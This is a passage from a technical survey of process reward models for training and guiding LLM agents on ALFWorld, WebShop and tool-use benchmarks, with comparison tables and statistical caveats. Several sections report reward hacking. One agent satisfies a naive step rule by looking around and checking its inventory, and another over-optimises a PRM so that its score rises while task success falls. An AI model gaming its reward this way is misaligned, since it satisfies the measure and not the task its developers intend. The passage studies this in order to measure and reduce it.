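| Base method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 to 90.0 | 63.7 to 92.9 | 59.1 to 72.2 |
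| GiGPO | 86.3 to 91.3 | 86.6 to 93.5 | 66.1 to 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 to 94.0 | 88.3 to 93.6 | 73.8 to 75.9 |

This is one of the better-controlled comparisons, because Fan and colleagues ran all three base methods themselves and tested the final agents on the same episodes. On ALFWorld, they trained GRPO agents with the scores, GRPO agents without them, and GiGPO agents three times each, on the same three sequences of games. The results in their table for PPO and two other training methods come from earlier papers.

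The gain is much smaller when the base method already assigns credit to individual steps. This suggests that GiGPO and DM-PRM partly solve the same problem, although the decision model still helps. Adding it to GiGPO also hurt performance on some tasks, such as games that require finding and placing two objects, where success fell from 81.1% to 67.8%.

DM-PRM helped most at the start of training, when most groups contained no successful rollouts. The GRPO agent with step scores reached 80% on ALFWorld after 70 updates. GiGPO needed 120, and plain GRPO did not reach 80% in 150. This fits the theoretical prediction that an outside source of scores should be most useful when success is rare.

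All the methods made the same number of attempts, but the agent with DM-PRM finished its attempts sooner. Its training used over a third fewer environment steps than plain GRPO and took less time, even including the wait for scores. These figures exclude the training of the decision model, which also brings in knowledge that GRPO lacks. Fan and colleagues did not test a larger agent, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain when the agent itself can recognise useful steps.

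They also replaced the decision model with a simple rule that scored an action 1 if it was valid and new and had an effect, and 0 otherwise. After 60 updates, the agent trained with this rule solved 11.4% of the games in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with DM-PRM. Scoring every step did not help by itself, because the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large.

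A judge can also choose where to make extra attempts instead of setting the scores. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces ProVer, in which a language model reads an attempt and proposes a segment that may have decided the result. ProVer then has the current agent generate new continuations and estimates the segment's advantage from their outcomes. It adds only positive estimates to GRPO's advantage.

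ProVer limits the damage from a bad judge because the judge picks the segments and fresh attempts determine their credit. If the judge picks an unimportant segment, the fresh attempts should give it little credit, so the mistake mainly wastes computation. With DM-PRM, a wrong judgement directly affects the agent's update. However, ProVer needs an environment that can resume from the middle of an attempt, as do the branching methods for training PRMs.

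ProVer had the best average result among the compared methods at two model sizes and in three environments. The comparison with GRPO did not exactly match compute, because ProVer's continuations add what the paper calls modest overhead. Using the judge to choose segments contributed to the gain. A smaller judge was good enough, which is encouraging for developers who cannot afford to have a frontier model read every attempt.

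### A better value model for PPO

PPO's value model is already supposed to assign credit to individual steps. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well it does this on ALFWorld and WebShop. They sampled several actions from the same point in an attempt and, after each action, ran the task to the end several times. They then checked how often the value model ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the measured results. The value model did fairly well near the end of a task, but its accuracy was close to chance in the third of situations farthest from the end.

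The test itself may cause some of that decline. Early actions often make only a small difference to the chance of success, so ranking them from a few continuations can also give the wrong order. Even a perfect value model would then seem to make mistakes. But accuracy also fluctuated during training, and the value model's error fell and then rose, which suggests a real problem with PPO.

Their method, SCALE, gives the value model a second output that predicts the probability $p_t$ that the attempt will succeed. The change in this prediction, $p_{t+1}-p_t$, becomes extra credit for the step. As in generalised advantage estimation, later changes also count, with decreasing weight. The result, $\hat A^S_t$, joins PPO's usual advantage:

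$$\hat A_t = \hat A^V_t + \beta\,c\,\hat A^S_t$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the overall weight. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how much better the predictions are than guessing the average success rate. If the second output predicts no better than that, $c$ is zero and the update uses PPO's ordinary advantage.

The table compares success rates over three runs, with PPO first and SCALE second.

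| Environment | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 54.4 to 93.4 | 80.4 to 97.4 |
| WebShop | 51.5 to 78.1 | 68.7 to 83.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 10.9 to 46.8 | 24.0 to 66.5 |

The paper states that all methods had the same budget of attempts, and SCALE's time per iteration was close to GRPO's. But the PPO and GRPO rows for ALFWorld and WebShop match Feng and colleagues' published results to the decimal, so SCALE was probably compared with those earlier runs. The ScienceWorld results do not have this problem, and SCALE's gain over PPO is larger with the 7B model than with the small one. SCALE's lead over the strongest rival in each of the table's six settings is only 1.5 to 4.1 points.

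In a pass-or-fail task, the expected final reward is already the probability of success, so SCALE's second output does not add a new kind of information. The improvement may come from using the outcomes better, since the second output has a different loss and no discount, and $c$ reduces its influence when it is unreliable.

Two tests with Qwen3-8B complicate this explanation. One used AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps, and the other used BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions.

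| Training | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| SCALE without the success output | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| SCALE without the credit from that output | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| SCALE | 51.8 | 49.1 |

These are average success rates over four attempts per task. Without any success prediction, the agent still beat PPO by about half of SCALE's total gain, so something else in the implementation must account for that half, perhaps the calculation of advantages for whole steps. Predicting success without using it for credit also helped, probably because it improved the part of the value model that both outputs share. The step credit itself added about five points on each benchmark.

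### Rejection sampling as a first stage

Some of these experiments use RFT to prepare the agent for a second method. *T$^2$PO*, for example, uses it before reinforcement learning, because an agent that almost never succeeds gives PPO or GRPO very little to learn from.

Song and colleagues measured the effect on WebShop by removing the expert attempts. Their second stage used whole-attempt DPO instead of PPO, but it had the same difficulty.

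| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| DPO on its own attempts | 12.5 |
| RFT on its own attempts | 48.4 |
| RFT, then DPO | 51.2 |
| SFT on expert attempts | 63.1 |

DPO alone made the untrained agent worse, whereas RFT more than doubled its score. This is probably because an untrained agent's better attempts are still poor, and DPO only teaches it to prefer them to worse ones, while RFT gives it complete successful examples to copy. Once the agent had learned the basics, DPO added another 2.8 points. These are single results for an old model, but they show that RFT can produce most of the improvement in a combined method. A comparison of later training stages should therefore start every method from the same RFT-trained agent.

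RFT trains on the agent's own successes, so it cannot start with an agent that never succeeds. Llama-2-7B-Chat solved none of the ALFWorld games before training, so it would have needed to train on expert attempts first. Feng and colleagues' Qwen2.5-1.5B agent solved 4.1% before training, or about five in a batch of 128 attempts, which was enough to start PPO and GRPO directly. As base models improve, fewer tasks will need training on expert attempts first.

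### Model size and borrowed baselines

The gains in percentage points often shrink as models grow, but larger models also have less room to improve. The next table shows the share of GRPO's failures that each method eliminated, using Feng and colleagues' GRPO results throughout.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 49% | 56% | 25% | 27% |
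| GRAFT | 90% | 93% | 59% | 49% |
| SCALE | 76% | 88% | 49% | 52% |

By this measure, the benefit of step credit is about as large at 7B as at 1.5B. None of these experiments goes beyond 8 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence about much larger agents. The top ALFWorld scores are also close to 100%, and the difference between solving 97.4% and 98.4% of the games is too small to rank two methods.

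Most of the studies average three training runs, and differences of a few points are within the usual variation between runs. The reported error ranges are not always comparable. Du and colleagues calculate standard deviations for their own method from three evaluations of one trained agent, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which is included in the ranges they copied for their baselines.

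The choice of GRPO baseline can matter more than any of this. On WebShop with the 7B model, Feng and colleagues' GRPO agent solved 66.1% of the tasks, while the one trained for the iStar paper solved 80.1%. GRAFT's 82.8% is 16.7 points above the first baseline and 2.7 above the second. The 80.1% is a best validation score, so the two baselines are not strictly comparable, but the 14-point gap between them is larger than GiGPO's published gain over GRPO on that task.

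## Choosing actions with a reward model at run time

A PRM can also improve an agent without changing its weights. At run time, the agent writes several candidate actions instead of one, and the PRM's scores determine which one it takes. Unlike training, which takes a lot of compute once, selection takes extra compute on every task.

### Three ways to select

Best-of-N over single steps, which Choudhury uses, is the simplest procedure:

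1. The agent writes N responses to the current situation, each with its own reasoning and action.
2. The PRM scores all of them.
3. The program carries out the highest-scoring action, and the environment returns an observation.
4. The agent starts again from the new situation.

This method also works on a live website, because only one action per step reaches the environment. It requires scoring actions the agent has not yet taken, which a PRM that predicts Q can do.

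In best-of-N over whole attempts, the agent completes N separate attempts from the start, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the result. The scorer can be an ORM or, as in Xi and colleagues' experiments, a PRM whose score for the last step stands for the whole attempt. The environment must restart for each attempt, and rejected attempts must not have lasting effects. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable flight ends up with eight tickets. The procedure is better suited to drafts that a developer can throw away, such as a piece of code.

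Beam search selects among unfinished attempts:

1. The program keeps N partial attempts.
2. For each of them, the agent writes M possible next actions.
3. The PRM scores all N × M extended attempts.
4. The program keeps the best N and carries out their latest actions.
5. It repeats this until the attempts finish or reach the step limit, then returns the one with the highest score.

Two surviving attempts may have the same parent, so the program must copy the parent state or replay the actions that led to it.

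Choudhury considers such a search impractical in unknown, random environments. Xi and colleagues, by contrast, assume that an action always has the same result, which lets them replay actions in their simulators. Beam search can work in WebShop, where a purchase has no consequences, but on a real shopping site the stock may change between replays and every purchase costs money.

| Procedure | Responses per step | What the environment must allow |
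|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 1 | one run |
| Best-of-N over single steps | N | one run |
| Best-of-N over whole attempts | N | N runs without lasting effects |
| Beam search | N × M | copying or exact replay of partial attempts |

In the mug example, suppose the PRM is accurate, and an agent that has taken and washed the mug still fails a quarter of the time through bad luck. Using the PRM to choose between two candidate actions at each step raises the success rate from 40% to about 59%, and choosing among eight raises it to about 75%. More candidates cannot raise it above 75%, because the PRM scores each action before the luck is known. Choosing among whole attempts with a perfect success check gives 64% with two attempts and 98% with eight, because the check is applied once each attempt has finished.

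### Beam search against RFT

Xi and colleagues compared beam search guided by AgentPRM (Fudan) with SFT and RFT in three simulators. The SFT and RFT agents made a single greedy attempt at each task, always writing the most probable text, while the search sampled more varied text. In the table, 8×8 means the search kept eight partial attempts and tried eight new actions for each. The "copied reward" row uses a PRM trained with the final reward as the target for every step. WebShop and TextCraft figures are success rates in percent, and BabyAI figures are average rewards times 100.

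| Method | WebShop, 0.5B | BabyAI, 0.5B | TextCraft, 0.5B | WebShop, 3B | BabyAI, 3B | TextCraft, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.5 | 37.6 | 27.8 | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| RFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 32.9 | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| ORM, 2×2 | 19.5 | 73.8 | 25.7 | 51.0 | 83.9 | 38.1 |
| ORM, 8×8 | 8.0 | 78.8 | 27.8 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Copied reward, 8×8 | 57.5 | 88.1 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
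| AgentPRM, 2×2 | 30.5 | 82.9 | 28.8 | 61.0 | 84.4 | 47.4 |
| AgentPRM, 4×4 | 51.5 | 87.7 | 29.9 | 72.5 | 89.6 | 51.5 |
| AgentPRM, 8×8 | 62.5 | 90.4 | 32.9 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

With the 3B model on WebShop, RFT scored 48.0%, while guided search scored 61.0% at its smallest setting and 76.0% at its largest. With the 0.5B model, the smallest search scored 30.5% on WebShop, below RFT's 39.0%. On TextCraft, even the largest search with this model only matched RFT, perhaps because the agent rarely proposed the right recipe for the PRM to choose.

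The test sets had only 100, 90 and 97 tasks. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 points for one result and about 7 points for the difference between two. The 13-point gap between RFT and the smallest search with the 3B model is therefore just under two standard errors. RFT's 8.5-point lead with the 0.5B model is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The 28-point gap between RFT and the largest search is more than four. (These figures treat the results as independent. Both methods attempted the same tasks, so the real errors are probably somewhat smaller.)

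When an ORM guided the 0.5B agent on WebShop, a larger search reduced success from 19.5% to 8.0%. An ORM learns from finished attempts, but beam search applies it to unfinished ones, and a larger search is more likely to find one that the ORM overrates. With the 3B agent, however, the ORM gave better results than RFT on all three tasks.

In the 8×8 searches, AgentPRM beat the copied-reward PRM by 21.5 points with the 3B model on WebShop, but by only 0.7 to 12.4 points in the other five comparisons. The 21.5-point lead is therefore not typical of the benefit of the Fudan training method. On grade-school mathematics, the 3B model scored about the same with all three reward models, between 71.2% and 73.4%.

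The search methods used far more compute than RFT at run time. For every response the RFT agent wrote, an 8×8 search needed 64 responses and 64 PRM scores. WebShop has a limit of six steps, so this search could need up to 384 responses per purchase instead of six. A 2×2 search needs four times as many responses as RFT. Xi and colleagues report no results for an RFT-trained agent that also searches with the PRM, so the table shows that search can beat a single attempt that uses much less compute, but not that search is a better use of a PRM than training.

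Beam search also did not consistently outperform choosing among whole attempts. With 64 responses per step, beam search scored 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 74.0% for best-of-64. On BabyAI, beam search scored 89.8 and best-of-64 scored 94.4. Choosing among whole attempts is easier in a simulator because it only requires restarts.

### QLASS and its baselines

QLASS, by Lin and colleagues, uses single-step selection with only two candidates per step. Its agent is Llama-2-7B-Chat after imitation training, and its PRM predicts the best result found from each step in a tree of attempts. In the table, best-of-6 chooses among six whole attempts using the environment's true reward. All figures are average rewards times 100.

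| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, new tasks | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Best-of-6, true reward | 67.9 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.8 |

QLASS's clearest gain is on ALFWorld. In new rooms, it solved 111 of 134 games, compared with 97 for ETO (the whole-attempt DPO method) and 89 for RFT. Its lead over ETO is about two standard errors. On ScienceWorld, it leads ETO by only 1.4 points.

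In one game, the SFT agent correctly cooled a lettuce in the fridge and put it on the countertop, then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. QLASS gave cooling the lettuce a very high score and closing the fridge only 0.10, so the agent using those scores to choose actions avoided the pointless ones and finished the task.

The best-of-6 baseline uses information that no deployed agent would have, namely which attempts succeeded. Yet in new rooms it solved only three more games than the SFT agent did with one greedy attempt. The SFT agent must have failed many of the same games every time, so no method of choosing among its six attempts could have solved them. Choosing at every step can do better because it changes the situations the agent reaches, and two options at each of 20 steps allow about a million different routes.

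The true reward may have helped QLASS too. The last line of Lin and colleagues' pseudocode selects the guided attempt with the highest final reward. Their listed settings specify one attempt per task for self-training but do not give the number for testing. They gave the methods that sample at run time the same search budget. A guided attempt with two candidates per step uses about twice as many tokens as an ordinary attempt, so a budget of six ordinary attempts would allow about three guided ones. If QLASS made more than one attempt per task in testing, part of the 82.8 came from choosing with the true reward rather than from the PRM.

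The same uncertainty affects the comparison at different token budgets. QLASS scored 70.3 with 240,000 tokens, while best-of-N scored 68.4 with 400,000 and had begun to level off. These scores match the WebShop results, so the token saving may not apply to ALFWorld. On WebShop, GPT-3.5-Turbo also paraphrased the instructions for QLASS and best-of-N, but not for ETO, to make the candidates more varied.

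Lin and colleagues took some baseline figures from earlier papers, including Song and colleagues' study of ETO. The PPO run in that study failed on ALFWorld, so QLASS's lead of more than 50 points over it is weak evidence about PPO. The comparison with ETO is more informative, although differences in setup could explain part of the gap.

### Best-of-16 after each round of training

Choudhury's results better separate the effect of selection from the effect of training, because he measured both on the same agent. After each round of online DPO with AgentPRM (Cornell), he tested the 3B agent on ALFWorld with one response per step and then with the best of 16. The table gives success rates in percent.

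| Agent | One response | Best-of-16 | Extra games solved, of 134 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before online DPO | 64.9 | 67.9 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 14 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 4 |

The first two rows use the same PRM. Selecting actions with it added 3 points to the starting agent, training on it added 9, and doing both added more than 19. Selection therefore helped most after training on the same scores, whereas it would have helped less if the two methods simply corrected the same mistakes. The trained agent probably proposed good actions more often, which gave the PRM better options to choose from.

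The gains of four games are within the sampling error. In each of those three rows, three of the four extra successes come from games that require placing two objects, although the test set has only about 17 such games.

InversePRM, which learns from expert demonstrations, gave a similar result. Selection raised the starting agent's success rate from 64.9% to at most 69.0%. After one round of training, its success rate was 82.8% with one response per step and 88.0% with selection. Choudhury concludes that the agent's quality matters more than the number of candidates. Adding candidates helped less in later rounds, partly because few failures were left and partly because the agent had begun to exploit errors in the PRM.

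### The same agent with different scorers

Zhou and colleagues used best-of-N to test critics. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B agent wrote N responses at each turn of the ColBench programming tasks, and one of four critics chose among them:

- the full SWEET-RL critic, which reads the reference solution
- the same critic without the reference solution
- a general 8B model that compares responses in pairs and reads the reference solution
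- a model with the reference solution that predicts the chance of success as a number

The full SWEET-RL critic produced the largest improvement as N grew. Removing the reference solution made the critic's choices much worse, and the general model helped only a little. Zhou and colleagues note that this experiment does not measure what the agent could do in real use. Someone who already had the finished code would not need an agent to write it, so the critic without the reference solution is the relevant one for a deployed agent.

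Web-Shepherd is a PRM for web agents that does not need the answer. It first turns the instruction into a checklist of subgoals, such as finding the right product category and applying a filter. It then reads the current page and a proposed action, writes a short assessment, and judges every item on the list. With $L$ items, the score is

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{yes})+\tfrac12\,P_l(\text{in progress})\Big]$$

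where $P_l$ is the model's probability for each verdict on item $l$. If one of four items is certainly complete, another is certainly in progress and the rest have not begun, the score is 0.375. The training data contain about 40,000 comparisons between a human expert's action and an action by a language model.

Kim, Chae and colleagues tested it on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent proposed five actions at each step. The table shows success rates in percent.

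| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.5 | 39.4 |

The 8B version raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 10.9 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. The gain for GPT-4o was less certain, at 7.9 points, or 1.5 standard errors. GPT-4o did worse when the weaker GPT-4o-mini chose its actions. GPT-4o-mini also did worse when it chose among its own candidate actions without a checklist, and its success rate fell to 15.8%. Extra candidates can therefore lower the success rate if the scorer is poor.

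The scorer's quality mattered more than its size here. Web-Shepherd also cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and a hundredth as much as GPT-4o. These savings are significant because each evaluation used about 81,000 input tokens on average. Kim, Chae and colleagues estimate that tree search with GPT-4o costs about $14,000 for all 812 WebArena tasks, or roughly $17 per task.

Web-Shepherd's mistakes often came from failing to predict an action's effect. For example, it gave a low score to scrolling down when the information the agent needed was just below the visible part of the page. It sometimes did not account for the effects of earlier actions, so the agent repeated those actions. Its checklists occasionally included a filter that the site did not have.

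### Scores from models that already exist

Oh and colleagues tested their progress advantage, which compares a trained model with its earlier version, in best-of-8 selection over whole attempts. They used four benchmarks: WebShop, two tests of using software tools (BFCLv4-MT and AgentDojo), and the airline part of $\tau^2$-bench, where the agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The table shows the average success rate across the four.

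| Choice of attempt | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| Random choice among eight | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice among eight | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Choosing with the progress advantage achieved about half of the possible improvement over a random choice. ThinkPRM, a 14-billion-parameter PRM trained on reasoning problems, achieved almost none of it. Oh and colleagues report that the progress advantage beat a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained specifically for one of the tasks.

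The gains came entirely from WebShop and the airline tasks. On WebShop, the Qwen agent's success rate was 42% with selected attempts, compared with 21% for a greedy attempt and 26.4% for a random choice. On BFCLv4-MT, the selected attempts did no better than greedy ones. On AgentDojo they did worse, but no scorer could have produced a gain there, because one greedy attempt did as well as a perfect choice among the eight sampled ones. The airline results are uncertain because that test has only 50 tasks, and the Gemma agent's rise from 34% to 48% represents seven of them.

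For each task, Oh and colleagues used whichever way of combining token scores worked best, which probably inflates the results, but they report that a single fixed option still beat the other scorers. Best-of-8 selection also needs eight whole attempts at the same task. That is possible with a simulated customer, but a real one would not have the same conversation eight times, and some attempts might change a real booking. The progress advantage can also score single steps, which would avoid the need for whole attempts, but the best-of-8 experiment did not test that use.

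### More candidates or more training

Selection can replace training when the developer cannot change the agent's weights. For instance, GPT-4o's weights are not public, but Web-Shepherd needs only the actions GPT-4o proposes. A developer can also use the same PRM with several agents, as Kim, Chae and colleagues did.

When training is possible, the better choice depends on how many tasks the agent will do. After Choudhury's first round, selecting among 16 candidates raised the success rate about as much as a second round of training did (to 84.3% and 85.8%, respectively). The second round needed either 10,000 or 70,000 new attempts up front (his figures conflict), while selection needs 15 extra responses at every step of every task. Generating 10,000 attempts takes about as many responses as the extra candidates for 670 tasks, and generating 70,000 takes about as many as those for 4,700 tasks.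 If the agent will do more tasks than that, training probably takes less compute. This estimate leaves out the compute for scoring candidates, training the new PRM and updating the agent.

Training is also better when the agent rarely proposes a good action. On TextCraft, the 0.5B agent needed 64 responses per step to match what RFT achieved with one. Adding selection to training helps more when the agent often proposes a good action but does not reliably choose it, as after Choudhury's first round. By the third round, few failures were left to correct, and the agent solved only four more games with 16 times as many responses.

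A developer can also use selection to collect better training data. Lin and colleagues trained an agent on attempts guided by QLASS, and it did better than one trained with RFT, even though RFT used the true rewards to filter its attempts. The trained agent keeps some of the benefit of the search without searching on every task.

*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses step scores during training only to decide which attempts to continue. The agent starts four attempts at a task, and a scorer rates them every few steps. The program splits promising attempts into two continuations and stops poor ones early. GRPO then trains the agent on all of these attempts using only outcome rewards. An inaccurate score can waste attempts or cut off a good one, but the agent never receives a reward for a high score. The method improved success rates by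 up to 9.3 points on FrozenLake, a small navigation puzzle, and up to 5.0 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs.

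## How often step scores are wrong, and what happens when agents exploit them

Measuring how often a PRM's scores are wrong requires steps whose quality is already known, because an agent's success rate depends on both the agent and its PRM. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 such test cases for agents that call software tools.

### Turning attempts into test cases

Each case contains the task history, a description of the tools, and two possible next actions, one right and one wrong. The PRM has to pick the right one, so guessing scores 50%. Li, Yao and colleagues took the tasks from four tool-use benchmarks and produced the wrong actions in two ways.

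In offline sampling, a program follows a reference solution up to some step and has a model choose the next action. If that action uses a different tool or different main arguments from the reference, it is used as the wrong action. The program never carries it out, so each case contains one isolated mistake. In online sampling, the model attempts the whole task. When it fails, a language model with access to the reference finds the first wrong step and writes a correction. These cases are closer to how agents fail in practice, but their labels depend on that language model's judgement.

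Li, Yao and colleagues had three language models check every pair, because an action that differs from the reference may be just as good. They kept the pairs all three accepted, discarded those all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 checked cases, people agreed with 96 of the labels.

| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
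| Claude 4.5 Haiku, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

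The four PRMs built for mathematics or websites averaged between 49.2% and 52.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Web-Shepherd, one of the four, had raised a web agent's success rate by 10.9 points, but its ability to judge clicks did not carry over to tool calls.

Li, Yao and colleagues trained the ToolPRM models from Qwen3-4B on part of the BFCL and ToolSandbox cases. ToolPRM-GRPO has the highest average in the table, but only because of its BFCL score. On GTA and ToolTalk, which were not in its training data, it averaged 79%, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 92% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 65% on these two benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 79%, while supervised training on the correct choices (ToolPRM-Base) lowered it to 52%.

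GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worse than guessing on BFCL, which is odd because both had helped check the labels. The check asked whether the listed answer was better, whereas the test shuffled the two actions, so the check's wording may have influenced the votes. Some BFCL cases also depend on unusual tool rules. In one, the user wants to copy files to another folder, but the copy command accepts only names in the current folder. The right action is to change folder first, and the wrong one is to copy using full paths. A model can learn such a rule more easily from similar training cases than from general knowledge.

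When Li, Yao and colleagues used the models to choose among eight candidates, the models that were more accurate on these cases produced larger gains. Models below 50% accuracy often made the agent perform worse than it did without selection.

### Good steps in failed attempts

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts judge each of the 8,509 steps in 1,000 complete attempts as correct, neutral or wrong. "Neutral" covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere. After a wrong step, later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake.

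| Source of tasks | Wrong steps in successful attempts | Correct steps in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| $\tau^2$-bench | 8.0% | 47.3% |

These percentages are the share of labels that would be wrong if a developer copied the final result to every step. Most of the errors would be in failed attempts. On BFCL, nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed attempts were correct.

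The two experts gave the same label 89.1% of the time. Three strong language models matched the final labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, even though the experts could see the models' suggestions while labeling. Fan, Chen and colleagues also tested 20 models as judges and found that these judges gave too many positive labels and often confused neutral steps with mistakes.

An average of step scores can be misleading even when the labels are right. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the agents in the study but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up on hard tasks before it could make many mistakes. An agent trained to raise its average step score might also learn to give up early.

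Accuracy can also mislead when errors are rare. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that operate computers, in which only about 500 of roughly 5,000 labelled steps are errors. A PRM that approved every step would be about 90% accurate but find no errors. The paper therefore reports F1, which combines the share of errors the PRM flags with the share of flagged steps that are errors.

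### Silent errors and useful mistakes

Agents that analyse data write code, run it and read the output. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that ordinary PRMs misjudge two kinds of step in this work.

A silent error occurs when code runs without raising an error but gives the wrong result. In one attempt, the agent said it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of deforestation. The program saved the image, but the zone was missing. The PRM marked the step as correct because it had read only the text, not the map.

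The other kind is a mistake that helps the agent learn about its data. For example, an agent that guesses a column name wrong gets an error message, looks up the real names and carries on. Ordinary PRMs gave such steps low scores even in attempts that ended with the right answer, so a search guided by those scores would tend to drop those attempts.

Qiu and colleagues' own model, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and can run code to check a step. It scores a correct step 1, a correctable error 0.5 and an irrecoverable error 0. They tested it on DABStep, a set of 450 data-analysis questions, by using it to choose among several attempts by a 235-billion-parameter agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

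| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7B | 29.1 | 26.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| The agent's own judgement | 35.6 | 37.6 | 39.8 |
| DataPRM, 4B | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

All the general PRMs did worse than taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model. Some also did worse when they had more attempts to choose from, as the ORM did in Xi and colleagues' beam search on WebShop.

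DataPRM's lead over the agent's own judgement is only five questions, well within sampling error. A version of DataPRM that reasoned about the text without running code scored 38.9% with 16 attempts, 4.7 points above GenPRM. Running code added about one point, and giving correctable errors a middle score added about one more. Most of DataPRM's advantage over general PRMs therefore seems to come from training on data-analysis attempts. Running code is the right way to catch errors like a missing risk zone, but such errors may be too rare to affect the total much.

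### Rising scores and falling success

A PRM can pass all these tests and still fail as a training signal. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the usual tests measure whether a PRM finds errors and ranks solutions correctly. They do not cover what happens when a system optimises its output for a high PRM score, as an agent does when trained on a PRM.

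Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 ALFWorld attempts and then trained the agent on the PRM's scores with online DPO. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the average PRM score on validation data kept rising. This is over-optimisation, in which the agent gets better at earning the score but worse at the task.

If he measured success on the 134 test games, the agent won 16 fewer of them, a fall of about 2.3 standard errors. The result also comes from a single run. In his separate experiment with 10,000 attempts, success fell to 32% and then recovered, so some of this drop could be temporary instability, but the rising PRM score makes over-optimisation the more likely explanation.

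Choudhury names two causes. The first is that the agent drifts away from the attempts that trained the PRM and reaches situations the PRM has no reliable basis for scoring. The second is too few training attempts, which leaves errors in the scores even for familiar situations.

Choosing actions by a noisy score raises the score of the chosen actions, even if the actions are no better. Suppose 16 candidate actions all have a true value of 0.6 and the PRM's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring candidate will score about 0.78 on average, but its true value will still be 0.6. The agent's success rate falls if the overrated actions are worse than the ones they replace.

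In AgentPRM (Cornell), rare actions are especially likely to be overrated because a single lucky attempt can set their target. If ten actions each appear in only one attempt and lead to success 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one gets a target of 1.

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that some of their scores would stop rising when the agent began to exploit errors. All the scores kept rising. This is understandable, since every part of the data came from attempts with the same gaps. If no attempt contains a certain kind of action, none of the models is trained on it, and they may make similar errors when scoring it. How much the models disagreed could still be informative, but he does not report it.

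### Retraining, penalties and more data

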